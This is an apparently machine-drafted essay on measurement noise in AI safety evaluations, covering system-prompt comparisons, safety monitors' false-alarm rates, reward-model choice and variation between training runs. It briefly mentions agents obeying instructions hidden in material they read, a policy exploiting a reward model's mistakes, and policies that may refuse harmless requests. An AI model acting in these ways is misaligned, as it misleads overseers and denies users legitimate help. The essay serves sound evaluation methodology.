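Gao and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 system prompts, and generated 128 answers to each question under each prompt. The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, but smaller than the noise on AIME, a mathematics contest. An automatic search for better prompts raised IFBench scores and left AIME scores flat.

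The same calculation shows how far to trust a safety comparison. Suppose a team tests many system prompts on 400 requests each, and each request has about a 6% chance of drawing a harmful answer. Sampling noise alone makes the measured rates vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, about 15% of the variance in measured rates comes from real differences between prompts. A prompt that scores 2 points better than average is then probably about 0.3 points better. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, real differences account for about 86% of the variance, and the same prompt is probably about 1.7 points better.

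Adding requests reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real differences. A system prompt that helps with one AIME question may hurt on another, and these effects cancel in the average. On AIME, the ratio of real differences to noise fell as the researchers added questions while keeping the number of answers per question the same. On IFBench, the ratio stayed constant because a good prompt tended to help with most questions.

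Neither test measures safety, but a safety instruction could behave either way. If an instruction makes the chatbot more careful about everything, its effect should become clearer as the test grows. Another instruction might prevent harmful medical answers but cause harmful legal ones, leaving an overall effect close to zero.

Gao and colleagues get around the problem by searching on the few questions where prompts differ most. Two AIME questions were enough to find a system prompt that also improved scores on other reasoning tests. This is a sensible way to find a good prompt, but the chosen questions exaggerate how much the prompt matters, so they measure its gain poorly.

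### Running the search again

A prompt optimizer makes random choices, so a second search can return a different prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports three independent searches, each of which found a prompt that beat the seed prompt on topics the search had not used. The gains ranged from 0.079 to 0.130, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. But the prompt that gained 0.079 on the new topics had gained 0.202 on the questions used to select it.

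In some optimizers, the leading score never falls during a search, even if the later prompts are no better than the seed. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes one where this happens because the optimizer scores each candidate once, on the validation examples it uses to choose the winner, and keeps that score while the candidate stays in contention. The paper notes that the winner's validation score is biased upward, since it is the highest of the whole search, and reports final results on separate test examples.

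Optimizers also have parts that a team can swap, and the noise of the whole may differ from what the parts suggest. For two sources of variation *A* and *B*,

Var(*A* + *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) + 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is zero if the sources of noise are independent. In an optimizer they often aren't, because one part's output becomes another part's input. If the optimizer keeps a prompt that scored well by luck, that prompt shapes the next candidates and their scores. A positive covariance makes the total variance larger than the sum of the separate variances, and a negative one makes it smaller.

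*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) adds three parts to an existing optimizer, GEPA: a memory, a selection rule that weighs several goals, and an evaluator that adapts during the search. On 50 arithmetic problems, the standard deviation of the final score between runs was 7.0 points for GEPA alone and 7.3 for the full system. With only the selection rule added, it was 4.7 points when the optimizer considered three candidates per round and 17.5 when it considered five.

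Singh argues that nobody could predict the full system's variance from its parts, but the evidence is weak. One argument adds the standard deviations of GEPA (7.0) and of the version with the adaptive evaluator (2.8) to get 9.8, well above the measured 7.3. But for independent sources we should add the variances, which gives a predicted standard deviation of 7.5, very close to the measurement. The samples are also tiny. With five runs, a measured standard deviation of 7.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 4 to 21, and the figure of 17.5 comes from only three runs. The formula still gives a team good reason to run the complete pipeline repeatedly instead of adding up noise estimates for its parts.

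Singh's results also show how the choice of comparison affects the credit. The seed prompt scored 62.4% before any optimization, while the full system averaged 46.4% and GEPA 34.0%. The three additions appear to be worth 12.4 points when the full system is compared with GEPA, but the full system scored 16 points below the seed prompt. Both optimizers had overfitted their prompts to 30 training examples.

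### A safety prefix that passed its pilot and then failed

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) gives a rare example of a safety prompt that researchers tested twice on the same models. In each simulation, ten copies of a model played residents of a closed facility where an authority figure made increasingly coercive demands. In the treated condition, all ten had a prefix of about 200 tokens in their system prompts that told them to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive acts and to protect vulnerable people.

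After studying Llama 3.3 70B, Fukui preregistered a test on two other models. To check that the prefix worked at all, the plan required agents with it to use more than 1.2 times as many protective words, such as offers of support or appeals to someone's rights, as agents without it.

GPT-4o-mini passed this check in a pilot with three runs per condition. A first Qwen model failed, so Fukui replaced it with another, Qwen3-Next-80B, which passed. The main experiment had ten runs per condition, and the prefix failed the check in all four combinations of model and language:

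| Model | Ratio in Japanese | Ratio in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.99 | 1.17 |

Using a small pilot as an entry test makes this kind of failure likely. Only models with a high ratio go on to the main experiment, but a ratio from three runs is noisy, so a model can pass by luck. Replacing a model that fails creates another chance for this to happen. Fukui disclosed the replacement, but that doesn't remove the bias.

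The prefix may still have improved safety in another way. Fukui's main outcome was an index of group dysfunction, which rises with private monologue and sexual content and falls with protective speech. In English, the index was lower with the prefix for both new models, as it had been for Llama, but the reduction was significant only for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.012), not for Qwen (p = 0.17). These reductions occurred without the mechanism that was supposed to produce them.

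### Failed repeats and real differences between models

Fukui interprets the failed check as a difference between models. On this view, Llama responds to the prefix with more protective language, and the other two respond in other ways. That could explain why the other two differ from Llama, but not why they passed in the pilot and failed later. The models and prompt were the same both times, so the pilot result failed to replicate.

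The comparison with Llama is also uncertain, because the main text gives Llama's ratios as 1.63 in Japanese and 2.41 in English, while a supplementary table gives 1.02 and 1.28. If the table is right, Llama also fails the check in Japanese.

Fukui also concludes that the prefix's harmful effect in Japanese is specific to Llama. The prefix raised the dysfunction index of Llama's groups by 0.77 standard deviations, and by 0.53 in a later experiment. The estimates for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen were −0.50 and −0.14, neither of them significant.

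Showing that two models differ requires testing the difference between their results, not just finding that one result is significant and the other is not. A rough calculation from Fukui's confidence intervals puts Llama's first result about 2.0 standard errors from GPT-4o-mini's and 1.4 from Qwen's. The difference from GPT-4o-mini is borderline, and the difference from Qwen could easily be chance. Fukui also ran Llama at a higher temperature than the other two, so the model was not the only thing that changed.

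Marchenko and Somov did test such differences directly. Four of their optimized prompts had significantly improved Gemma's balanced accuracy on the group where the seed prompt did worst. They gave the same prompts, unchanged, to two other models of similar accuracy:

| Optimizer and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first prompt, Amharic comments | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
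| GEPA, second prompt, Amharic comments | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, "verbatim" genre of MultiNLI | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, "verbatim" genre of MultiNLI | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the four gains transferred. All eight differences from Gemma were significant after correction, and so were the three losses on MultiNLI. Luck in the original selection would shrink a gain towards zero on a new measurement, but would not turn it into a significant loss. These prompts seem to have corrected errors specific to Gemma.

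This is an interaction, meaning that the prompt's effect depends on the model. A team that credits a system prompt with a safety gain should therefore measure the gain again when it updates the model. The gain may well carry over, since the system prompts that Gao and colleagues optimized for Qwen3-4B also helped a larger model from the same family. Marchenko and Somov's evidence comes from only four prompts, and they did not test any on a newer version of Gemma.

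### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

A monitor that blocks requests adds its own refusals to those of the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%* and found that the monitor's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the content that reached it. To credit a safety improvement to a new monitor, a team therefore has to look at the monitor's own decisions as well as the safety of the whole system.

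Many monitors give each conversation a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations, but it also flags more harmless ones. If a new monitor has a lower threshold than the old one, it can catch more harmful conversations without being any better at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

Marchenko and Somov's Amharic results show how much of a gain can come from strictness alone:

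| Prompt | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60% | 16% |
| Seed with one line changed to prefer "toxic" when unsure | 76% | 30% |
| Optimized by GEPA | 85% | 29% |

The optimized prompt's catch rate was 25 points higher than the seed prompt's, but changing one line of the seed to make it stricter was enough to gain 16 of those points. The optimized prompt beat the stricter seed by the other 9 points at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so those 9 points are the part of the gain that reflects better judgement, at least on Gemma.

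When monitors produce scores, a team can set their thresholds so that each flags, say, 1% of the same harmless conversations, and then compare the monitors on new conversations. If the monitor is a prompted model that answers only yes or no, the team can compare the new prompt with stricter and more lenient versions of the old one.

Small differences in a monitor's false-alarm rate matter because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, and one with a rate of 1.2% flags about 12,000. The second monitor may catch a few more harmful conversations, but reviewers have to check about 2,000 more false alarms.

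Detecting such a difference requires a large sample of harmless examples. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitoring systems and reported each one's detection and false-alarm rates. Its content-moderation test of user requests has 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless examples. If a monitor flags three of the 300 harmless examples, its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Two monitors with the same result on this test could therefore produce very different workloads in use.

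### Why rare harm leaves few informative cases

Suppose the chatbot team has collected 100 harmful transcripts and set its old and new monitors to the same false-alarm rate. The old monitor catches 80 of the transcripts and the new one 87. Because both monitors read the same transcripts, the team can compare them case by case:

| | New monitor catches it | New monitor misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches it | 75 | 5 |
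| Old monitor misses it | 12 | 8 |

The monitors agree on 83 transcripts, which provide no evidence about which one is better. The comparison rests on the other 17. If the monitors were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 in either direction. There are 9,402 ways for 17 tosses to give five heads or fewer, out of 131,072 possible sequences, so

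*p* = 2 × 9,402/131,072 ≈ 0.14.

The 7-point gain is not significant. A split of 13 to 4 would have given a p-value of 0.049, so a single transcript or a single wrong label could have changed the conclusion.

If the true rates matched this table, the team would need about 270 harmful transcripts for an 80% chance of a significant result. With one harmful conversation in 10,000, it would have to collect about 2.7 million conversations to find that many.

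To compare two monitors, the team can run both on the same traffic and label only the conversations that exactly one of them flagged, because the paired test uses no others. This would show which monitor catches more harm, but not what share of all harm either one catches, since the team wouldn't label the conversations that both missed.

Teams often write or generate harmful examples to get a larger sample, but these may be easier to recognise than real ones. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left borderline content out of their content-moderation test, and the best systems they tested caught 93% to 96% of harmful content. The leading specialised monitors and the leading general-purpose models did not differ significantly. Within a family of models, more capable versions did not reliably detect more harm, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. A team that upgrades its monitor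 to the latest model in the same family might therefore benefit mainly from fewer false alarms.

### How much monitor scores vary between runs

Little has been published on repeated runs of safety monitors. The best comparison again comes from Waibl and colleagues, who ran their content-moderation tests five times and gave a 95% interval for every rate. But they deliberately used clear-cut examples, whereas real traffic includes borderline cases, where verdicts are most likely to change between runs.

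When developers train a monitor themselves, the training seed is another source of variation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports results for a safety classifier trained with three seeds on each of three datasets, and describes the standard deviations as generally low. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, and the experiment doesn't show how often one classifier would still beat another after both were retrained.

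Tests of defended agents can be much less stable. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) includes a control on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Two copies of the same system, with identical settings and the same random seed, gave different verdicts on 116 of 397 cases. One had compiled its plan of calculations from scratch, and the other had loaded it from a cache.

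If such changes are independent and equally likely in both directions, they would typically move the overall attack success rate by about 2.7 points. A team that restarts its server to install a new defence could therefore mistake an effect of the restart for an effect of the defence. The paper proposes randomizing settings that should not matter, such as the seed, separately for each run or matched pair of runs. The team can then test whether the defended and undefended results differ by more than this variation would produce.

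Agents also sometimes end a task without showing whether the attack worked. In one run with a defence based on delimiters, attacks succeeded in 120 of the 329 conclusive cases, or 36%. Across all 400 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 30.0% to 47.8%. A new defence that only changed which cases were conclusive could therefore appear to make the agent safer.

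## Swapping reward models and retraining

Unlike a new system prompt or monitor, a new reward model changes behaviour only through another round of training, and every step of that training involves chance.

The developer first collects answers that people or a judge have labelled as good or bad, and trains the reward model to predict those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, and the reward model's training involves random choices. The developer then trains the language model (the policy). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy writes the next batch, so an unusual early batch changes what the policy writes later, and two runs of the same recipe can produce different policies.

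If the chatbot team swapped its reward model, retrained once and saw the share of harmful responses fall from 8% to 5%, the cause could be the new reward model, luck in the training run or noise in the test. Choosing a reward model known to be more accurate would not rule out luck, because a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how the trained policy will behave.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

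Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks the way people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are perfectly accurate. But training strengthens an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, which is 0.5 in both cases. The good answer exceeds it by 0.4 with the first reward model and by only 0.01 with the second, so the initial push towards the good answer is 40 times weaker with the second.

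Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = ½ × average of (score of one answer − score of another)²,

where both answers are random draws from the policy. They proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the lower limit ten times as high.

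In the two-answer example, multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would solve the problem. For this reason, the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model spreads its scores widely over answers that the policy never writes and gives similar scores to the ones it does write.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, with seven sources of reward. One was ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. Five were reward models trained on ArmoRM's rankings, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. On the policy's own answers, these five ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs correctly, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The seventh kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved the scores closer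 together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.11.

The perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included an accurate model with low variance. An index that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

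Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model that looks better after one epoch may look worse after six, so a team that compares two reward models at a single stopping point may credit one of them for a difference that depends on when training stopped. Accuracy also matters more when a developer uses a reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, because a perfectly accurate model is then always the best choice.

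The best reward model also depends on the policy at the start of training. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models using four public reward models, which scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on a standard accuracy test. No single reward model was best for every starting policy. The least accurate one had the highest reward variance for all of them and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

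Marchenko and Somov found the same kind of interaction between prompts and models. A reward model that made last year's chatbot safer may do little for this year's, because the new chatbot writes different answers. The experiments measured general answer quality with three runs per combination, so they don't show how large the effect is for safety.

### A safety gain credited to a reward model

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit a new reward model with a large improvement in safety. Their method is meant for training data in which some labels are wrong. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each other label is to be wrong, and adjusts the reward model's training to compensate.

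To test the method, they took a dataset of answers labelled for safety, kept 5% of the training labels clean and deliberately flipped some of the rest. They trained reward models on these data with their own method and with several others, starting from the same base model each time. Each reward model then trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the resulting safety scores out of 100 on three tests, for the uncorrected ("naive") reward model, the strongest rival method and CleanRM:

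| Reward model | Fit to clean labels (R²) | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench, FFT, DAN | Llama 3.1 8B: HarmBench, FFT, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.652 | 66.5, 28.7, 59.5 | 52.2, 39.9, 46.3 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 74.9, 44.3, 67.8 | 66.7, 55.9, 54.0 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 79.4, 51.5, 75.0 | 69.6, 58.2, 57.5 |

CleanRM beats the naive model by 11 to 23 points, but some of that gain may come from better data rather than from the method, because only CleanRM had access to the trusted labels. TrainRef also used the trusted labels, so it is the fairer comparison, and CleanRM beats it by only 2 to 7 points.

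The main text doesn't report the number of training seeds or margins of error for these safety scores, but the results contain some indirect evidence about noise. Pan and colleagues tested policies for six reward models, and the order of the safety scores is the same on all three tests and for both policies. It also matches the order of R², which measures how closely a reward model's scores match the clean labels. A given order of six would occur by chance only once in 720 tries, so the quality of the reward model almost certainly affected safety in this experiment. R² may have predicted safety so well here because, unlike accuracy, it falls when a reward model compresses its scores into a narrow range.

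The evidence that CleanRM is better than TrainRef is much weaker. The same luck in training affects all three tests of a trained policy, so if each reward model trained each policy once, there are only two independent comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, CleanRM would win both about a quarter of the time.

Pan and colleagues also report no results on harmless requests for these policies in the main text, so some of the higher safety scores could come from policies that refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

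### How much the result changes between training runs

To judge whether a lead of 2 to 7 points could be luck, a team needs to know how much the score changes when it repeats the training. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured this for a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites. The agent made a specific mistake on each of several sites. On a job-search site, for example, it acted as if it had switched on a filter for remote jobs when it had never clicked it. A separate model, called the verifier, judged the agent's progress and supplied the correct action. Training combined a reward based on those judgements with imitation of the correct action.

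Sahu and Pandey repeated the training five times for each mistake and tested the agent on new screens where it needed the correction. For the remote-jobs filter, the agent made the right click on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of those screens across the five runs, compared with 5% before training. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from a run that scored 0 out of 14 that training could not fix this mistake. They withdrew that claim after the repeats.

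Teaching the agent to stop after placing an order was a much steadier correction. It worked on 97% of screens, with a standard deviation of 6 points across runs, compared with 35 points for the filter. Like the filter, filling in a particular form field was unstable, averaging 71% with a standard deviation of 26 points.

To find the sources of the variation, the researchers collected three fresh batches of training data for each of three mistakes and trained with eight seeds on each batch. Converting their standard deviations into shares of the total variance gives:

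| Correction | Batch of training data | Training seed | Unexplained differences between runs | Choice of test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ordering | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Fill in the right field | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click the filter | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

The training seed accounts for at most a tenth of the variance. Fixing the seed would not make these runs repeatable, because runs with identical settings can still diverge. One filter configuration scored 5% after one training run and 86% after a second. Researchers often report results "over five seeds", which is useful mainly because it involves training five times.

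A repeat that reuses one batch of data can miss much of the noise. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from a single batch for the filter task, the standard deviation was 18 points, compared with 36 points with fresh batches. None of the 24 runs on those subsets scored below 10%, but 3 of 10 runs on fresh data did. Similarly, retraining only the policy with the same finished reward model would test that particular reward model. To test the method that produced it, researchers would also need to collect new labels and train the reward model again.

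Sahu and Pandey also calculated how their noise could affect another team's result, a published gain of 7.7 points in a different agent's success rate. If that agent's runs varied as much as theirs, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, a comparison based on single runs would show a loss 33% to 44% of the time, depending on how they modelled the spread. Even a true gain of 20 points would look like a loss 25% to 34% of the time. They did not rerun the other agent, whose results may vary far less, so the calculation doesn't show that its gain was false.

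Smaller variation between runs can also hide a gain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training datasets and recipes by accuracy on a Greek test, and built five new datasets to try to improve it. Then they repeated one configuration with three seeds, changing nothing else, and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

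Much of the drop in the second run came with a failure to follow instructions. The model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. The language and length of its reasoning varied much less. Almost all of it was in Greek after each run, and the median lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The same training recipe can therefore give consistent results for one behaviour but not for another, so a team can't assume that a safety score is as noisy as a capability score.

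### Why some repeated results look steadier

Other papers report repeated results that agree within a few points, but they often repeat only the test. In *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to use diagnostic tools while building machine-learning systems. Training raised one Qwen model's success rate from 35.6% to 69.2%. The researchers ran each of 25 tasks ten times per model but did not retrain between runs, so the repeats don't show how well another agent trained with the same recipe would perform.

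Similarly, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 experiments on training data for agents, with standard errors from three runs of each test task. These errors are mostly below 2 points, and they include variation in the agent's attempts at the tasks but not variation from training.

Their tables do contain what looks like an accidental repeat. The researchers ranked 95 sources of training tasks, and SWE-smith, a collection of software problems, came first. They then tried mixtures of the best sources, including one "mixture" of SWE-smith alone. The two entries for SWE-smith are 32.3% and 30.7% on one test, 17.6% and 14.8% on another, and 6.4% and 4.5% on a third. The second score is lower each time, by less than 3 points. The winner's curse predicts a drop like this, because SWE-smith was chosen as the best of 95. But both entries could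 come from one trained model tested twice, so this is weak evidence about retraining.

Some recipes do give steady results when researchers retrain. This seems to depend on how precisely the training specifies the behaviour and how often the starting model already produces it. The "stop" correction is a single fixed action that the training data demonstrates directly. The filter requires a click at a precise position, which the untrained agent chose in only 1.4% of its attempts. Some runs learned from those rare clicks, and others never started to improve. The instability also depended on the model. A smaller agent that clicks more readily learned the same correction in 71% to 100% of cases across four settings, with no collapse.

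Sahu and Pandey split the training method for the "stop" correction into its two parts, imitation and reward, and ran each three times. Imitation alone worked on 100% of the test screens. Reward alone worked on none, because the untrained agent never tried to stop at that point and a reward can only strengthen actions that the agent tries. A team that tested only the full method, which scored 97%, might have credited the reward signal with an improvement that came entirely from imitation.

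A reward model also gives the policy no example to copy. By this reasoning, a new reward model should have steadier effects on refusals that the policy already writes fairly often than on a new kind of safe answer it almost never writes. None of these experiments tests that prediction on safety scores.

### How many training runs a claim needs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, calculates how many runs a team needs to detect a gain. Suppose the team trains each version *n* times and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gain Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the extra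 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ².

With Verma's σ of 5 points, detecting a gain of 5 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 25/25 = 15.7 runs of each version, or 16 rounded up. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a gain of 3 points requires 44 runs of each version and a gain of 2 points requires about 99.

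The required number also depends strongly on σ:

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version for a 5-point gain | For a 3-point gain | For a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points (assumed earlier for the chatbot) | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 4.4 points (Greek accuracy) | 13 | 34 | 76 |
| 5 points (Verma) | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 30 points (website agent, hard corrections) | 566 | 1,570 | 3,532 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula assumes σ is known, but a team with two or four runs has to estimate it.

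At a σ of 5 points, the chatbot team would need 88 trained models to test its 3-point gain properly. Raoof and colleagues used 160 GPU-hours for each experimental fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model, so 88 of them would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. Testing this one claim would therefore take close to the number of runs in their whole series of experiments. Testing on more requests would not reduce the number of runs much, because including the noise from a fresh set of 400 requests in every run raises the requirement only from 44 runs per version to 47.

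But a σ of 5 points may be too high for this chatbot, because its harmful share is between 5% and 8% and can't fall below zero. If σ is 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, about four or five runs of each version could be enough. The team can't tell which case applies until it has measured σ on its own safety test.

That measurement is itself uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the standard deviation of 4.4 points across their three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting a 3-point gain would take 10 runs per version at the low end of that range and more than 1,300 at the high end. Three runs are therefore enough to show that a small gain is in doubt, but too few to estimate how many runs would settle the question.

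Verma warns that the standard deviation in the formula must come from the spread between independent training runs, not from the variation between saved versions of one model during training or the margin of error from a limited number of test questions. A single run can't support a claim of a 2-point gain from training, but it can be enough for a claim about a finished system when many measurements of that system are available, such as how fast it produces text.

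Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with weights stored in a 4-bit format gave results that varied about a third as much as those from the standard 16-bit format. The number of runs needed depends on σ², so this cut it from 56 to about 7. Verma had earlier claimed from a single run that the 4-bit format matched the 16-bit format in quality, but withdrew the claim when it didn't hold up under the same calculation.

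By the formula, if training noise had a standard deviation of 5 points and each version had one run, the standard error of a difference would be 7.1 points. CleanRM's lead of 2 to 7 points over TrainRef would then be within about one standard error. So would the 5.4-point lead of a new reward signal in MLToolBench. Yu and colleagues trained agents with different rewards from the same starting point and for the same number of attempts, and on a separate set of 30 tasks the new reward scored 24.6 against 19.2 for the best alternative. The overall gain from training in that paper, almost 34 points for the larger model, is too big for noise of this size to explain.

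### A frozen control and a safety loss that disappeared

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) considers noise in testing and noise in training together. It studied self-training, in which a model trains on its own answers. In each of three rounds, Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 256 mathematics problems and trained on a selection of them. One method, STaR, kept the solutions that matched the answer key. Another used no answer key and kept the solutions that agreed with the model's majority vote over eight attempts. For comparison, the researchers also used a method they expected to work, training the model on solutions from a larger model.

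They also ran the same tests on a frozen copy of the model as a control. Because this copy received no training, any gain or loss it showed was false. When it answered 200 problems twice at temperature zero, it seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9 between the two runs. Most of these changes came from the way the server batches requests. Sampling 128 answers per problem, and changing a problem's status only after a clear shift in its success rate, reduced the false changes to one.

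A common measure of new ability did worse. It counts the problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. On a set of difficult contest problems, the frozen model solved 7 of the 25 problems on the second test that it had never solved on the first, a false gain of 28%. It solved each of the seven only once in 128 attempts, so requiring two correct answers reduced the false gain to zero and seemed to fix the measure.

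That zero was also luck. Every training experiment had begun with a test of the untrained model, so Xu and colleagues already had eleven independent tests of it. Comparing each with every other, in both directions, gave them 110 comparisons in which the model had not changed. With the stricter rule, the average false gain was 5.8%, slightly more than the 4.8% they had measured after majority-vote training. If they had relied on one control, they would have credited the training with a new ability it had not produced. Four tests of the untrained model were too few for a reliable estimate of the false gain, which settled to within 2 percentage points only with nine.

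A frozen model can't reveal noise from training, because nobody trains it. For that, the researchers repeated the training with three seeds. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training method and test | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 175 mid-difficulty problems | +4.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Majority vote, 60 contest problems | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
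| Larger model's solutions, 60 contest problems | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 |

On the 175 problems, the majority-vote method improved accuracy with one seed and reduced it with two, while STaR improved it by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed. A team that trained only once, with seed 0, would have credited majority voting with a gain of 4 points.

Combining the problems from two of the seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076 for the difference between STaR and majority voting. Xu and colleagues chose not to report this as a significant difference, because each seed affects the results on all the problems at once. With three seeds, there are only three independent results per method, however many problems each model answers.

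They also tried using the majority vote as a reward, which is closer to training with a reward model. On the contest problems, all three runs collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. Judged by the reward alone, the run that collapsed after two updates seemed to be going well just before the end. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, while the share of the model's test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

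The safety result came from a small side test of whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as some earlier studies had found. With 10 prompts, the STaR model's refusal rate fell by 10 points, equivalent to one prompt changing from refused to answered. The rate also moved up and down between rounds instead of falling steadily. The researchers then wrote a set of 50 prompts, asked each one four times and ran the test three times. The refusal rate fell by 5, 1 and 0.5 points in the three runs, so most of the original drop had disappeared.

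The majority-vote model's results on the same 50 prompts were less consistent. Its refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points in the three runs. The second change is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4 points. All three runs tested the same saved models, so the differences between them came entirely from the testing. A researcher who ran only the second test could have reported that self-training erodes safety.

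Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change from self-training is probably smaller than about 11 points, which they calculate is the smallest change their test could reliably detect after allowing for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. The effect could therefore be zero or large enough to matter. Even this conclusion is somewhat too strong, because failing to detect a change doesn't rule it out, and the interval from the second run extends well beyond 11 points. The test also counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the start, so it would have missed a shift towards politer ways of declining.

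Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 240 prompts, about five times as many. Running the same 50 prompts more times would help much less. Adding prompts would measure Xu and colleagues' existing models more precisely, but the method's effect on accuracy changed direction between seeds, so its effect on refusals would also need testing in newly trained models.

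## Re-examinations of published gains

The fall in refusals first seen in *Phantom Gains* mostly disappeared when the same researchers ran a larger test. Measuring how often this happens would require listing many credited gains, retesting each one and counting how many reappear. Several groups have done something close to this, though most studied capability (how well a model performs a task) rather than safety.

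Deep reinforcement learning, an older branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn by trial and error, went through a similar re-examination. Each training run takes a lot of computation, and Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that most published results on the field's standard tests were single estimates from a few runs.

### Reasoning models tested again

In early 2025, many groups tried to make a small public model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, better at mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested nine of the resulting models on the same software and type of hardware. It used the best sampling settings for each model and ran each test taken from a mathematics contest with ten sampling seeds. It did not retrain any model, so the repeated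 runs do not measure how much scores vary with luck in training.

The contest tests are very short. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Running the same test on a different computing cluster changed one model's score by up to 8 points.

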